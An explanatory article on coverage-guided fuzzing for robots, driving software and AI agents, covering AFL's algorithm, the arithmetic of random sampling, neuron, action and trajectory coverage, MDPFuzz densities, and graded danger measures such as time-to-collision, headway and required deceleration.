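# Coverage-guided fuzzing for finding failures in robots and AI agents

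## How fuzzing works and why random sampling misses rare failures

Fuzzing means testing a system automatically with many generated or mutated inputs and watching for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzing also saves any input that makes the system do something new and builds further tests from it. The course text *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) traces the idea of fuzzing to a night in 1988, when a thunderstorm put noise on the telephone line that one of the text's authors was using to connect to a UNIX computer. Barton Miller and colleagues then built a tool named FUZZ to test the reliability of ordinary UNIX programs. Coverage guidance came later and made fuzzing a mainstay of software security. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2021) credits it with helping to reveal tens of thousands of flaws.

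Since about 2018, researchers have been applying the method to systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as self-driving software, robots, and language models that use tools. Adapting it isn't straightforward, because these systems act on surroundings that change in response and their decision rules aren't written as code.

### Systems that act in a loop

An image parser reads a file, processes it and stops. A robot runs in a closed loop: it observes, decides and acts, and the action changes what it observes next. Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the loop as two functions, using a simulated car from the F1TENTH autonomous racing competition. The controller g takes the sensed state y and returns a command u. The physics simulator f takes the current state x, the command u and an outside disturbance w, moves the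 world forward by one time step, and returns the next sensed state:

u = g(y), then next y = f(x, u, w)

The starting position is fixed, so a test input is the whole sequence of disturbances. In the experiments, the fuzzer altered the cars' velocities, and a run counted as a failure when a car hit the track boundary or another car. A disturbance at step 40 leaves the car slightly off its line, so it senses a slightly different stretch of track, and every later command may differ. When g is a trained neural network, roboticists call it a policy, meaning the rule that turns observations into actions. A scenario is the full description of one simulated test: the place, the objects or other road users, their motion, and any instruction given.

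A software agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, runs in the same kind of loop but receives text instead of sensor readings. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) describes Gentoo, a system in which a coding agent has a terminal and the source code of a Java library. The agent writes a program that generates test inputs, runs it, reads a report on which branches of the library the inputs rarely reached, and revises the program. Each command the agent runs is an action, the machine's files and processes are the surroundings, and the text that comes back is the next observation.

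Gentoo falls outside this subject because its agent is a tool for fuzzing ordinary Java libraries, and a failure would be a bug in the library. When an agent is fuzzed, the agent itself is under test, and a failure is something it does, such as deleting a file it should have left alone. The two fields share so much vocabulary that a paper's title is a poor guide to which one it belongs to. Vikram found that, across seven libraries, coverage guidance typically added less than 3% to the branch coverage of the agent-written generators, a difference that was not statistically significant, whereas it significantly helped every human-written generator. So guidance may add little when the test inputs are already well made.

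### The loop in AFL

Most later tools copy the design of AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a fuzzer for compiled programs. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*, from the project that continues AFL, gives the algorithm in a few steps, which amount to this:

1. The user supplies some initial inputs, for instance a few small valid image files. These are the first seeds, a seed being any stored input from which the fuzzer makes new ones, and they go into a queue.
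2. The fuzzer selects the next seed from the queue and trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
3. It mutates the seed, which means making small changes to it: flipping bits, adding small integers, deleting or inserting blocks, joining parts of two seeds.
4. It runs the program on each mutated input. An oracle, the procedure that decides whether a run counts as a failure, checks the outcome.
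5. It compares the parts of the program that the run exercised with everything earlier runs exercised.
6. If the run reached something new, the input joins the queue as a seed. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it, and the loop starts again.

For ordinary software, the oracle takes almost no work to write, because a crash is a failure whatever the program is for. Robots and agents rarely fail so plainly, so someone has to write a rule for what counts as failure. For the racing car, a collision flag from the simulator was enough. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested neural networks for driving and other tasks without correct answers to check against, so it compared the outputs of several networks on the same input. If one network steers left where the others steer right, one of them is probably wrong.

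What counts as new in step 5 determines which inputs the fuzzer keeps. AFL splits a program into stretches of code without branches and records each jump from one stretch to another, called an edge. Suppose one run visits A, B, C, D, E and the next visits A, B, C, A, E. AFL keeps the second because it contains two new edges, C to A and A to E. A third run that goes round the loop A, B, C several times before finishing through D and E takes a new path but has no new edge. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an older description of AFL by its creator, the fuzzer doesn't treat that path as new. It does count roughly how often a run takes each edge, in ranges (once, twice, three times, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), so a loop running twice for the first time counts as new, but a change from 47 rounds to 48 doesn't.

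This coarseness is deliberate, because a fuzzer that kept every distinct path would accumulate too many seeds to work through. With AFL's rule, the queue for most programs ends up with between 1,000 and 10,000 entries. Nagy and colleagues found that 25 of the 27 fuzzers they surveyed record edges, and reported that fewer than one in 10,000 test inputs add any coverage. The method is still practical for ordinary programs because each run takes so little time.

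### Why partial progress matters

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, explain the benefit with a program that reads a four-character word and crashes on exactly one:

```
if (s[0] == 'b')
  if (s[1] == 'a')
    if (s[2] == 'd')
      if (s[3] == '!') abort();
```

A blind tester that draws four random bytes must get all four right at once. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the chance is one in 256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of notes for the university course SWEN90006, gives the same figure for a close variant of the program.

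A coverage-guided fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and uses it as a seed for further mutations. In this example, each mutation replaces one of the four characters, chosen at random, with a random byte. If the starting word fails the first test, a mutation produces a leading "b" with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024. The new word reaches the second condition, so the fuzzer saves it as a seed. From a seed such as "bill", the fuzzer needs another 1,024 mutations on average to get the "a" in second place, and as many again for each of the last two characters. These add up to only about 4,000 mutations because the fuzzer can find the characters one at a time, whereas blind search has to get all four right at once, so their probabilities multiply.

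The figure of 4,000 assumes that the fuzzer spends only the effort each seed needs. Fuzzing researchers call the rule that sets this effort a power schedule. With a fixed schedule of 65,536 mutations per seed, Böhme and colleagues calculate that the fuzzer would generate about 256,000 inputs before the crash. This is wasteful, but blind search would need some 16,000 times as many.

The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, an online textbook chapter with runnable code, tested a Python version of the program with 30,000 inputs, starting from the word "good". The blind mutator got past only the first condition. The guided one reached all four conditions but had not yet triggered the error. Its stored seeds at the end were "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", the last of which was one character away from triggering it.

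The gap can also be large on a real program. AFL++ reports a test on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of changes to text files, with a dummy text file as the only seed. Blind fuzzing over a comparable number of cycles reached 228 stretches of code, while AFL reached 1,765. In a second test, which started from a valid input and left out AFL's random mutations, blind fuzzing reached 1,101 and AFL reached 1,452. These are the developer's own measurements on one program, and the second test changed both the seed and the mutations. Still, the smaller gap fits the pattern in Vikram's results that a good starting input leaves less for coverage guidance to add.

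Coverage guidance helps only if the program has intermediate steps that the coverage measure can register. If the program compared the four bytes in a single operation, "bad4" and "zzzz" would produce the same coverage, and the fuzzer would have no partial progress to keep.

### The arithmetic of random sampling

The obvious alternative for a robot or an agent is random sampling: draw each scenario independently from a fixed distribution, run it, and count failures. Let p be the probability that a single run fails. The expected number of runs E up to the first failure follows from a short argument, which Böhme and colleagues use for mutations. Either the first run fails, with probability p, or it doesn't and the tester is back at the start with one run spent:

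E = p × 1 + (1 − p)(1 + E), which gives E = 1/p

At a failure rate of 0.5%, a failure takes 200 runs on average. An average is a poor basis for a test budget, though. The probability of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for n = 200 comes to only 63%. For a 95% chance, n has to satisfy 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

If a system fails in 0.5% of runs, a tester needs 598 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a small failure rate p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p. At a failure rate of 0.05%, it rises to 5,990. Finding a particular fault also takes more runs when the failures have several causes. If the 0.5% consists of five unrelated faults, each responsible for failures in 0.1% of runs, the tester needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one particular fault, and most of the failures along the way will be repeats or come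 from the other faults.

The number of runs matters little when the program is fast. According to Böhme and colleagues, AFL often runs 80,000 inputs in about a minute, so 598 runs take less than half a second. In the racing experiment by Sheikhi and colleagues, though, random testing completed 499 tests in 10,000 simulated seconds, or about 20 seconds each. At that rate, 598 runs would take more than three hours of simulated driving.

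An advantage of random sampling is that it can bound the failure rate. If 598 independent runs all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5% for scenarios drawn from the sampled distribution. A guided search doesn't support such a claim because it deliberately favors unusual inputs. However, random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. If run 299 narrowly avoids a collision, the sampler is no more likely to try a similar scenario in run 300.

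### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

Applying AFL to the policy fails because a neural network often executes the same lines and takes the same branches whatever the numbers in its input. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a neural network in its basic form is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The underlying software does contain branches, but many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which stay the same from one input to the next. When the same code runs for two inputs, the network's decisions can differ only because of the values it computes.

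Pei and colleagues found that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the systems they tested. In one of their examples, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. If the two images execute the same code, a fuzzer that tracks only edges discards the second because it covers nothing new. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) explains that ordinary coverage testing assumes inputs that exercise the same code produce similar behavior, but inputs crafted to fool neural networks break that assumption.

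Sheikhi and colleagues tested Atheris, a conventional coverage-guided fuzzer, on the racing software and scored each method by how widely its crashes were spread around the track. Over five runs, the median score was 3.28 for Atheris and 16.34 for purely random inputs. They say one of the main reasons for Atheris's poor result is that it shuffles bytes and shifts bits, which hardly changes a sequence of driving inputs in a meaningful way, so coverage guidance is not solely responsible. Their own fuzzer, which edits whole commands and looks for stretches of track with few crashes so far, scored 21.06. That result deserves some caution because their fuzzer optimises this score, but the comparison between Atheris and random inputs doesn't have this problem.

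One response is to look for novelty inside the network by recording which artificial neurons an input activates. A simple count of the neurons activated so far nears its maximum too quickly to guide the search. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated close to 100% of a network's neurons. For systems that act in a loop, two other signals can replace code coverage. The first is behaviour coverage, which records what the system did in its surroundings, such as where on the track a car crashed or which tools an agent called and in what order. The second is a graded measure of how close a run came to failing, whereas the oracle reports only whether it failed. In driving, the usual example is time-to-collision, the time until two bodies would meet if both kept their present velocity.

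Fuzzing the four-line program required only one signal because every new branch was also one step nearer the crash. Driving scenarios need separate signals for new behavior and closeness to a collision, because either can occur without the other. For example, a car that takes an unusual line through an empty bend has done something new but is no closer to hitting anyone. If it follows its usual line and misses a pedestrian by half a second, it may have done nothing new, yet a small mutation of that scenario could well produce a collision.

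## Coverage: what it means to have tested a behaviour

A fuzzer that looks for new behaviour uses a coverage measure to decide when two runs did the same thing. Usually it sorts runs, or moments within them, into groups, and a run counts as new if it reaches a group that no earlier run reached. Every measure leaves out some differences between runs in the same group, and some of these can matter for safety.

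Testers use coverage in two ways. During the search, the fuzzer uses it to decide which inputs to keep as seeds. Afterwards, testers cite the total as evidence of how thorough the testing was. A measure can be useful for one purpose and of little help for the other.

### Code coverage of a written plan

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have executed. Instruction coverage counts single instructions. Branch coverage counts the two outcomes of each conditional jump, so it reaches 100% only when every condition has evaluated to both true and false. Neither measure is much use on a neural network, but both can be useful for the hand-written programs that still direct some robots. In these robots, separate modules handle navigation and grasping.

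*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Plan-Based Robotics* (Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler, 2023) describes fuzzing a plan written for CRAM (Cognitive Robot Abstract Machine), a software framework for household robots. The simulated robot had to sort milk, cereal and bowls onto three shelf boards, one for each type. A standard fuzzer, libFuzzer, generated strings of bytes, with each pair of bytes describing one object. The first byte set the object's type and whether it started on the table or on one of the boards, and the second set its position there. After each run, a checker tested whether any objects were in the wrong place.

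The authors also defined action coverage, the share of possible robot actions that the tests have triggered. They sorted similar actions into 87 groups because positions vary continuously. Pick-up actions fall into six groups, based on the arm and the type of object. Put-down actions fall into 72, based on the arm, the type of object and the target position. Running the same line of code again with a different arm or object can therefore increase action coverage.

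The fuzzer ran 30 times for five hours each, ten times guided by each measure, and found the same seven errors in every run. Instruction and branch coverage reached their highest attainable values after 98 seconds on average, while action coverage took 6,802 seconds, or nearly two hours. Of the 210 first discoveries (seven errors in each of 30 runs), 94 came after code coverage had stopped rising, and only two came after action coverage had. In every run, the fuzzer first found the error of placing an object two boards too low after code coverage had stopped rising.

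Meywerk and colleagues conclude that action coverage is the better indicator of thorough testing. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because most discoveries will already have been made by the time any measure that takes two hours to fill up does so. Using action coverage to guide the fuzzer made no clear difference to how quickly it found errors. The researchers suspect that libFuzzer isn't very sensitive to the choice of measure. They didn't run it without guidance, so the experiment can't show whether any of the measures helped the search.

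Code coverage can't distinguish one of the seven errors from a normal run. If an object stood too near the back edge of a board, the shelf hid it from the robot's camera, and the robot left it where it was. The plan then executed the same code as it would have if the object hadn't been there.

### Neuron coverage

When Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, they meant it as the counterpart of code coverage inside a network. A neuron is a single computing unit, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one test input:

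neuron coverage = (neurons whose largest output over all test inputs exceeds t) / (all neurons)

In the experiments, a single random input executed all of the code but typically activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The tool computed how each pixel in an image affected the neurons' outputs and changed the pixels accordingly. On average, it reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

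They illustrate the idea with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car, ordinary test pictures will rarely reveal the error, because few of them show clowns. Simple neuron coverage doesn't require a picture of a clown either. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the colour neuron, so both count as covered even though no test has activated them together. Later measures therefore count combinations of neurons, within one layer or across several.

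If neuron coverage is to guide a search for faults, test sets with higher coverage should contain more faults. Most studies that checked this found little or no link. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images and compared their coverage with their share of adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a network. For a demanding measure called Sign-Sign Coverage, the correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural (unaltered) images the network misclassified.

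High coverage also does not indicate that a network is robust. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with several measures of how well networks withstand small changes to their input. Some of the correlations were weakly negative, and many were not significant.

There is some evidence in favour of coverage-driven methods. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that they find fewer defects than methods that use the network's gradients to search directly for inputs that produce a wrong answer. However, retraining with the gradient-based methods didn't repair the defects that the coverage-driven ones had found, so the two approaches seem to find different kinds of defects.

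Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Any new input tends to raise coverage, so they compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that only contained noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. They call the coverage criteria "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. Coverage did rise with the variety of a test set's contents in most of the 33 configurations they tried, and using it to guide input generation raised the yield of adversarial inputs by a few per cent.

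These studies judge a network one input at a time, but in a closed loop a single wrong output often does no harm. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) forced a simulated driving policy to steer hard left or right in some of the 100 frames of a ten-second run. None of 1,000 runs ended in a collision when they altered one frame, compared with 11.5% of runs when they altered half the frames. Even a perfect detector of wrong steering commands would therefore flag many runs in which the car recovers.

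The activations carry information about failure. Pang and colleagues found that runs leading to crashes produced clearly different activation patterns from normal runs. They built a detector on these patterns that scored above 0.78 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring only the share of neurons activated so far reduces these patterns to one percentage, which probably discards most of the information the detector used.

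### Coverage of physical states

CPSFuzz, the racing fuzzer built by Sheikhi and colleagues, treats the controller as a black box and measures where in the physical world the failures happened. The user chooses a few variables and a range for each. On the race track there was only one, the car's position on the lap from 0 to 100%. CPSFuzz puts a bell curve of area 1 over the position of each crash and computes the area under the outline of all the curves together:

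S = ∫ max N(b; P(y), σ²) db

The maximum is over all crashes y found so far, P(y) is the position of crash y, σ sets the width of the curves, and the integral runs over every position b in the chosen range.

Two crashes at the same spot have identical curves, so the second adds nothing to the score. Two crashes a distance d apart score 2Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, if both lie well inside the range. The score approaches 2 when they are far apart. In the paper's example, crashes at 20 and 60 score 2.0, and a third at 25 raises the total to 2.595, where a simple count would give 3. These numbers fit a σ of 3.

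To make a new test, CPSFuzz takes its least-used seed. It finds the part of the track with the lowest score and the stretch of the seed's commands that applies there. It then inserts, deletes or replaces commands in that stretch only. If the cars get through the changed run without crashing, the new sequence also becomes a seed.

With σ set to 1, as in the experiment, the outline can't rise above 0.399 at any point, so the score over 100 points of track can't exceed 39.9. CPSFuzz scored 21.06, or 53% of that maximum, and random testing scored 16.34, or 41%. Random testing found many more crashes, roughly 420 compared with roughly 170 for CPSFuzz, but most of them were on the first 40% of the lap.

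CPSFuzz also did better on an older measure, which groups neighbouring crashes into clusters. It produced six clusters and six isolated crashes, while random inputs produced four clusters. This is better evidence than the score, because CPSFuzz optimises the score but not this measure. However, new crashes between two clusters can merge them, so finding more crashes may lower the count.

These results all come from one benchmark, where crashes were unusually easy to find, since 84% of the random tests ended in one. The score counts only crashes, so it can't guide the search before the first one. If a policy failed only once in 2,000 runs, CPSFuzz's score would stay almost flat for most of the search. The position on the lap also doesn't identify the cause of a crash. If a car hits the wall in one run and another car in the next, both at the same bend, the second crash adds nothing to the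 score.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, removed the dependence on crashes by applying the same score to every state that a run visits. Their method picks a target state in a thinly covered region. It then steers the system there with the help of a surrogate model, meaning a cheap model trained on earlier runs that predicts what the system will do. They compared it with random testing and with S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for violations of a formally stated requirement:

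| System | Coverage Explorer | Better of the two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | about 2,450 | about 300 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 5,500 | about 2,300 |
| Automatic transmission | about 490 | about 360 |

Steering towards empty regions clearly reaches more states. The comparison measures only coverage, which S-TaLiRo wasn't built to maximise, so it doesn't show whether steering this way also finds more failures.

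### Trajectory coverage on the road

A natural way to measure coverage for a car in traffic is to record where it drove. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) divides the driving area into one-metre squares and defines trajectory coverage as the set of squares that the car under test has passed through. The fuzzer keeps a scenario as a seed if it takes the car into a square that no earlier run entered.

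One experiment tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, at a simulated San Francisco junction. The area measured about 124 by 62 metres, or roughly 7,700 one-metre squares. The fuzzer changed only the positions of the surrounding vehicles. In 40 simulations, it produced two collisions and one near-collision. AV-Fuzzer, which searches for scenarios that leave the car little room, produced one near-collision, and random placement produced none.

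In one of the collisions, the car hit a traffic cone on the double yellow line in the middle of the road. Stopped vehicles ahead and to the right had led Apollo to borrow the lane on the left, and its planner hadn't checked what kind of line separated the two lanes. Trajectory coverage ought to help find this sort of fault, because a car that crosses the centre line enters squares it never touches in normal driving.

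The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If random placement also caused collisions in 5% of runs, 40 runs would still produce no collisions about 13% of the time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the squares may affect the result and that the car may never reach some of them. The measure also records only the car's own path, so it counts a slow drive along an empty lane and a fast drive along the same lane, just behind a cyclist, as the same behaviour.

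### How cells multiply

The grid can also include speed, heading and the positions of other road users, but each new variable multiplies the number of cells. With ten bins per variable, two variables give 100 cells. Describing the motion of a robot arm with six joints takes twelve variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each joint, which give 10¹² cells. Including objects on the table would add more.

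Suppose each simulated run takes 20 seconds and enters 100 previously unvisited cells. Visiting the whole grid would take ten billion runs, or more than 6,000 years on one machine. Many cells are physically impossible, but nobody has a list of them, so testers can't tell what percentage of the reachable cells they have covered.

The grid is also too large for coverage to guide the fuzzer well. At 100 cells per run, 10,000 runs reach at most a millionth of the grid, so almost any mutation that visibly changes the arm's motion will land in an unvisited cell. The fuzzer will then keep nearly every input, and its choice of seeds will be hardly better than chance. Using two bins per variable would reduce the grid to 4,096 cells, but each joint angle would then be recorded only as "low" or "high".

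Designers keep the number of variables small. CPSFuzz used one and Hu and colleagues used two, while Meywerk and colleagues used 87 groups of actions. The choice is a guess about where failures will differ from one another. Designers face the same choice when testing a robot arm among household objects or a software agent that calls tools, although the variables there are harder to name.

### The density of a state sequence

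MDPFuzz does without cells. It estimates how common each kind of run has been so far and treats uncommon ones as new. The name refers to Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting step by step in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The fuzzer changes only the starting state, for instance the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and records the sequence of states that follows. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_M, it computes the density

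p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(s_t, s_t+1) / p(s_t), for t = 0 to M − 1

The fraction is the joint density of two consecutive states divided by the density of the first, which gives the density of the next state given the current one. Multiplying these values along the run gives the density of the whole sequence. This multiplication is valid only if each state includes everything that affects the next one.

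The numbers come from two statistical models, one of single states and one of pairs of consecutive states, with each pair joined into one list. Both models are Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell-shaped distributions and can approximate any smooth density if they have enough components. In the driving experiment, a state had 17 numbers and a run had 100 states, so a direct model of whole runs would have needed 1,700 dimensions. The two mixtures need 17 and 34, however long the run is.

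An example with ordinary probabilities shows why the pairs matter. Suppose a car spends half its time in the left lane (L) and half in the right lane (R). For two consecutive steps, the pairs L, L and R, R each have probability 0.49, and L, R and R, L each have probability 0.01. The run L, L, L then has probability 0.5 × (0.49/0.5)² ≈ 0.48, whereas L, R, L has probability 0.5 × (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0002. The second run is about 2,400 times less likely because the car swerves out and back, but if both lanes have already been visited, a grid that records only lanes would count neither run as new.

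A low density means that little in the earlier runs resembles the new one. In an example by Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer saves its starting state as a seed. The fuzzer also updates the two mixtures, which raises the sequence's density to 0.048. Similar sequences now lie above the threshold and no longer count as new, much as AFL ignores an edge it has already recorded. Updating the mixtures keeps the method fast. Comparing a new run with each of 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds, whereas the mixtures need a quarter of a second however many runs came before.

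The fuzzer also keeps a starting state if its run earns a lower total reward than the run of the seed it came from, since a low reward suggests trouble. When guided by reward alone, without novelty, the fuzzer found far fewer crashes. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the reward-only version nearly stopped finding new crashes after four hours and soon ran out of seeds, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight hours. This experiment compared only two versions of MDPFuzz, so it doesn't show how either would do against random sampling.

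The density isn't a probability, and its size depends on the units of measurement and the length of the run, so a threshold of 0.01 is meaningful only for the system it was set for. Like AFL's edges, the formula uses only neighbouring states, so a run made up entirely of familiar steps gets an unremarkable density even if those steps have never been seen in that order before.

### Hard cases

In the five-hour shelf-sorting experiment, code coverage reached its maximum after about 0.5% of the time. After that, the percentage stayed the same whether a run repeated an old success or revealed a new error. By contrast, action coverage stopped at 59.3% because the plan could never perform some of the listed actions. A tester who took that figure to mean that testing was incomplete would have kept looking for the missing 40%. Because the density in MDPFuzz has no maximum, it can keep guiding the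 search but can't indicate when testing is complete.

A fuzzer that rewards new states can also spend its runs on harmless variation. A robot arm reaching for a cup can hold its elbow at many heights, and each height counts as a new state even if every run ends with the cup safely in the gripper. The fuzzer will keep collecting elbow positions for as long as it runs. Leaving the elbow out of the coverage measure prevents this, but then a run in which the elbow knocks over a lamp may look the same as the others.

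Coverage is a poor guide for safety testing when a single cell contains both a safe run and a dangerous one. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist twice along the same squares of road, leaving a gap of 1.5 metres the first time and 0.3 metres the second. Trajectory coverage counts the second run as a repeat, so the fuzzer discards it. Smaller cells don't guarantee a fix, because the boundary between a miss and a collision can still run through one of them. Halving the cell width also creates four times as many cells in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. To keep the second run, the fuzzer needs a graded measure of danger, such as the size of the gap.

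## Time-to-collision and other graded measures of danger

An oracle would pass both runs in which the car overtook the cyclist, because it didn't hit anyone in either. A search also needs to know how close each run came to a collision, because it improves its inputs step by step. Suppose a tester varies the moment at which a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a simulated car:

| Pedestrian steps out at | Closest distance | Oracle |
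|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | 6 m | pass |
| 4.5 s | 4 m | pass |
| 5.0 s | 2 m | pass |
| 5.5 s | 0 m | fail |

After three runs, a tester who sees only the last column has no reason to try a later moment rather than an earlier one, whereas the distances show the trend after two runs. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, explain that true-or-false requirements don't suit hill climbing for this reason. Hill climbing makes small changes and keeps those that improve a score, but every passing run gets the same score, however close it came to failing. A driving scenario has no equivalent of the nested conditions that showed partial progress in the four-character program, so the tester has to supply a number that measures it.

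### Time-to-collision

Distance alone is a crude choice, because 5 metres is plenty in a car park and very little on a motorway. Time-to-collision (TTC) takes speed into account. For one car following another in the same lane,

TTC = gap / closing speed

If the follower drives at 20 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s, with 30 metres between them, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second and the time-to-collision (TTC) is 3 seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap never closes and TTC is infinite.

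Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of such measures, give a version for any two road users:

TTC(t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 for which p₁(t + s) = p₂(t + s), or infinity if there is none

The positions p₁ and p₂ are predictions, so TTC depends on the prediction method, which usually assumes that both velocities stay constant. A low TTC means that little time remains to brake, not that a collision will happen. In the example, the follower would normally brake well within the 3 seconds.

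Time-to-collision (TTC) comes from road-safety research, where failures are also rare. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, point out that risky habits at an intersection can persist for years before they cause enough crashes to show up in the statistics. Researchers therefore began to study conflicts, which are near-crashes and happen far more often. According to Westhofen and colleagues, General Motors popularised the idea in 1968. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at traffic lights, credits TTC itself to Hayward's 1972 work.

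### Duration, crossing paths and braking

TTC changes from moment to moment, so a fuzzer has to make one score out of many values. Taking the lowest is simple but ignores how long the danger lasted. Two related measures include the duration by means of a threshold τ, often 1.5 seconds:

time exposed TTC (TET) = total time during which TTC ≤ τ

time integrated TTC (TIT) = ∫ (τ − TTC(t)) dt, over the times when TTC(t) ≤ τ

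Suppose TTC drops to 1.0 second for 0.2 seconds in one run, and to 1.2 seconds for 4 seconds in another. The first run is worse by lowest TTC, but the second is worse by both TET (4 seconds versus 0.2) and TIT (1.2 versus 0.1). Unlike TET, TIT also depends on how far TTC falls below the threshold.

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It measures how long an area of road stays empty between two users:

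PET = time when the second user enters the area − time when the first user leaves it

If a cyclist clears a crossing at 12.0 seconds and a car enters it at 12.8, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.8 seconds. PET uses only what happened, so it needs no prediction. Salah and colleagues stress that it therefore comes too late to warn a driver, but this hardly matters for a fuzzer, which scores each run after it has finished. A bigger drawback for fuzzing is that PET is undefined if the second road user stops short of the crossing, however hard they had to brake. If the two collide, both occupy the crossing at once, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) assigns a PET of zero.

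Required deceleration is the braking that the follower needs to avoid a crash. Under constant braking a, removing a closing speed v uses up v²/(2a) metres of the gap. Setting that distance equal to the gap gives, for a leader at constant speed,

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

For the 30-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the required deceleration is 1.7 m/s², which is gentle braking. Doubling both the gap and the speed leaves TTC at 3 seconds but raises the required deceleration to 3.3 m/s². A fuzzer guided by TTC would rate the two situations as equally dangerous, although the second requires braking twice as hard.

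### Cases where TTC stays infinite

When one car follows another at the same speed, their closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite whether they are 10 metres or a kilometre apart. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a 10-metre gap is dangerous if the leader brakes and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. Both cars need the same braking distance, but the follower first travels 30 metres at full speed. This is more than the 10-metre gap, so it hits the leader.

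The collision doesn't depend on how hard they brake, as long as both brake equally hard and keep braking until they stop. A one-second reaction isn't unusually slow either. The *Behavioral Safety Assessment* paper sets the boundary for a fast response at 0.7 seconds and for a slow one at 1.5, based on how quickly human drivers brake.

TTC falls quickly once the leader brakes. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², TTC drops from infinity to 3.1 seconds after half a second, and to 1.2 seconds by the time the follower begins to brake. The cars touch about 2.2 seconds after the leader starts braking. TTC therefore shows this danger only once the emergency has begun. If none of a fuzzer's scenarios includes a braking leader, following at 10 metres and following at 60 metres both score infinity. The fuzzer then has no basis for keeping the 10-metre scenario, even though adding a hard stop to it would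 cause a crash.

Several measures reviewed by Westhofen and colleagues can distinguish the 10-metre gap from the 60-metre gap. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, which gives a third of a second at 10 metres and two seconds at 60. In the braking example, the follower avoids a crash only if its headway is longer than its reaction delay. Potential time-to-collision is the time until a crash if the leader brakes at a constant rate and the follower keeps its speed. When the two start at equal speeds, it is √(2 × gap / a), or 1.8 seconds for the 10-metre gap and braking at 6 m/s². Worst time-to-collision is the time to the earliest possible crash across all the paths the two vehicles could take.

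Another remedy is to calculate required deceleration on the assumption that other vehicles brake suddenly. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) computed how hard each vehicle would have to brake if all the others suddenly slowed at 3.4 m/s². In the 10-metre case, the ordinary formula gives zero, but under this assumption the follower would need 3.2 m/s² if it braked at once and 4.1 m/s² after a one-second delay.

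Under such pessimistic assumptions, dense traffic in which everyone keeps a short distance scores badly on headway continuously, usually without a crash. A fuzzer that minimises headway may therefore fill its queue with tailgating and never produce the hard stop that makes tailgating dangerous.

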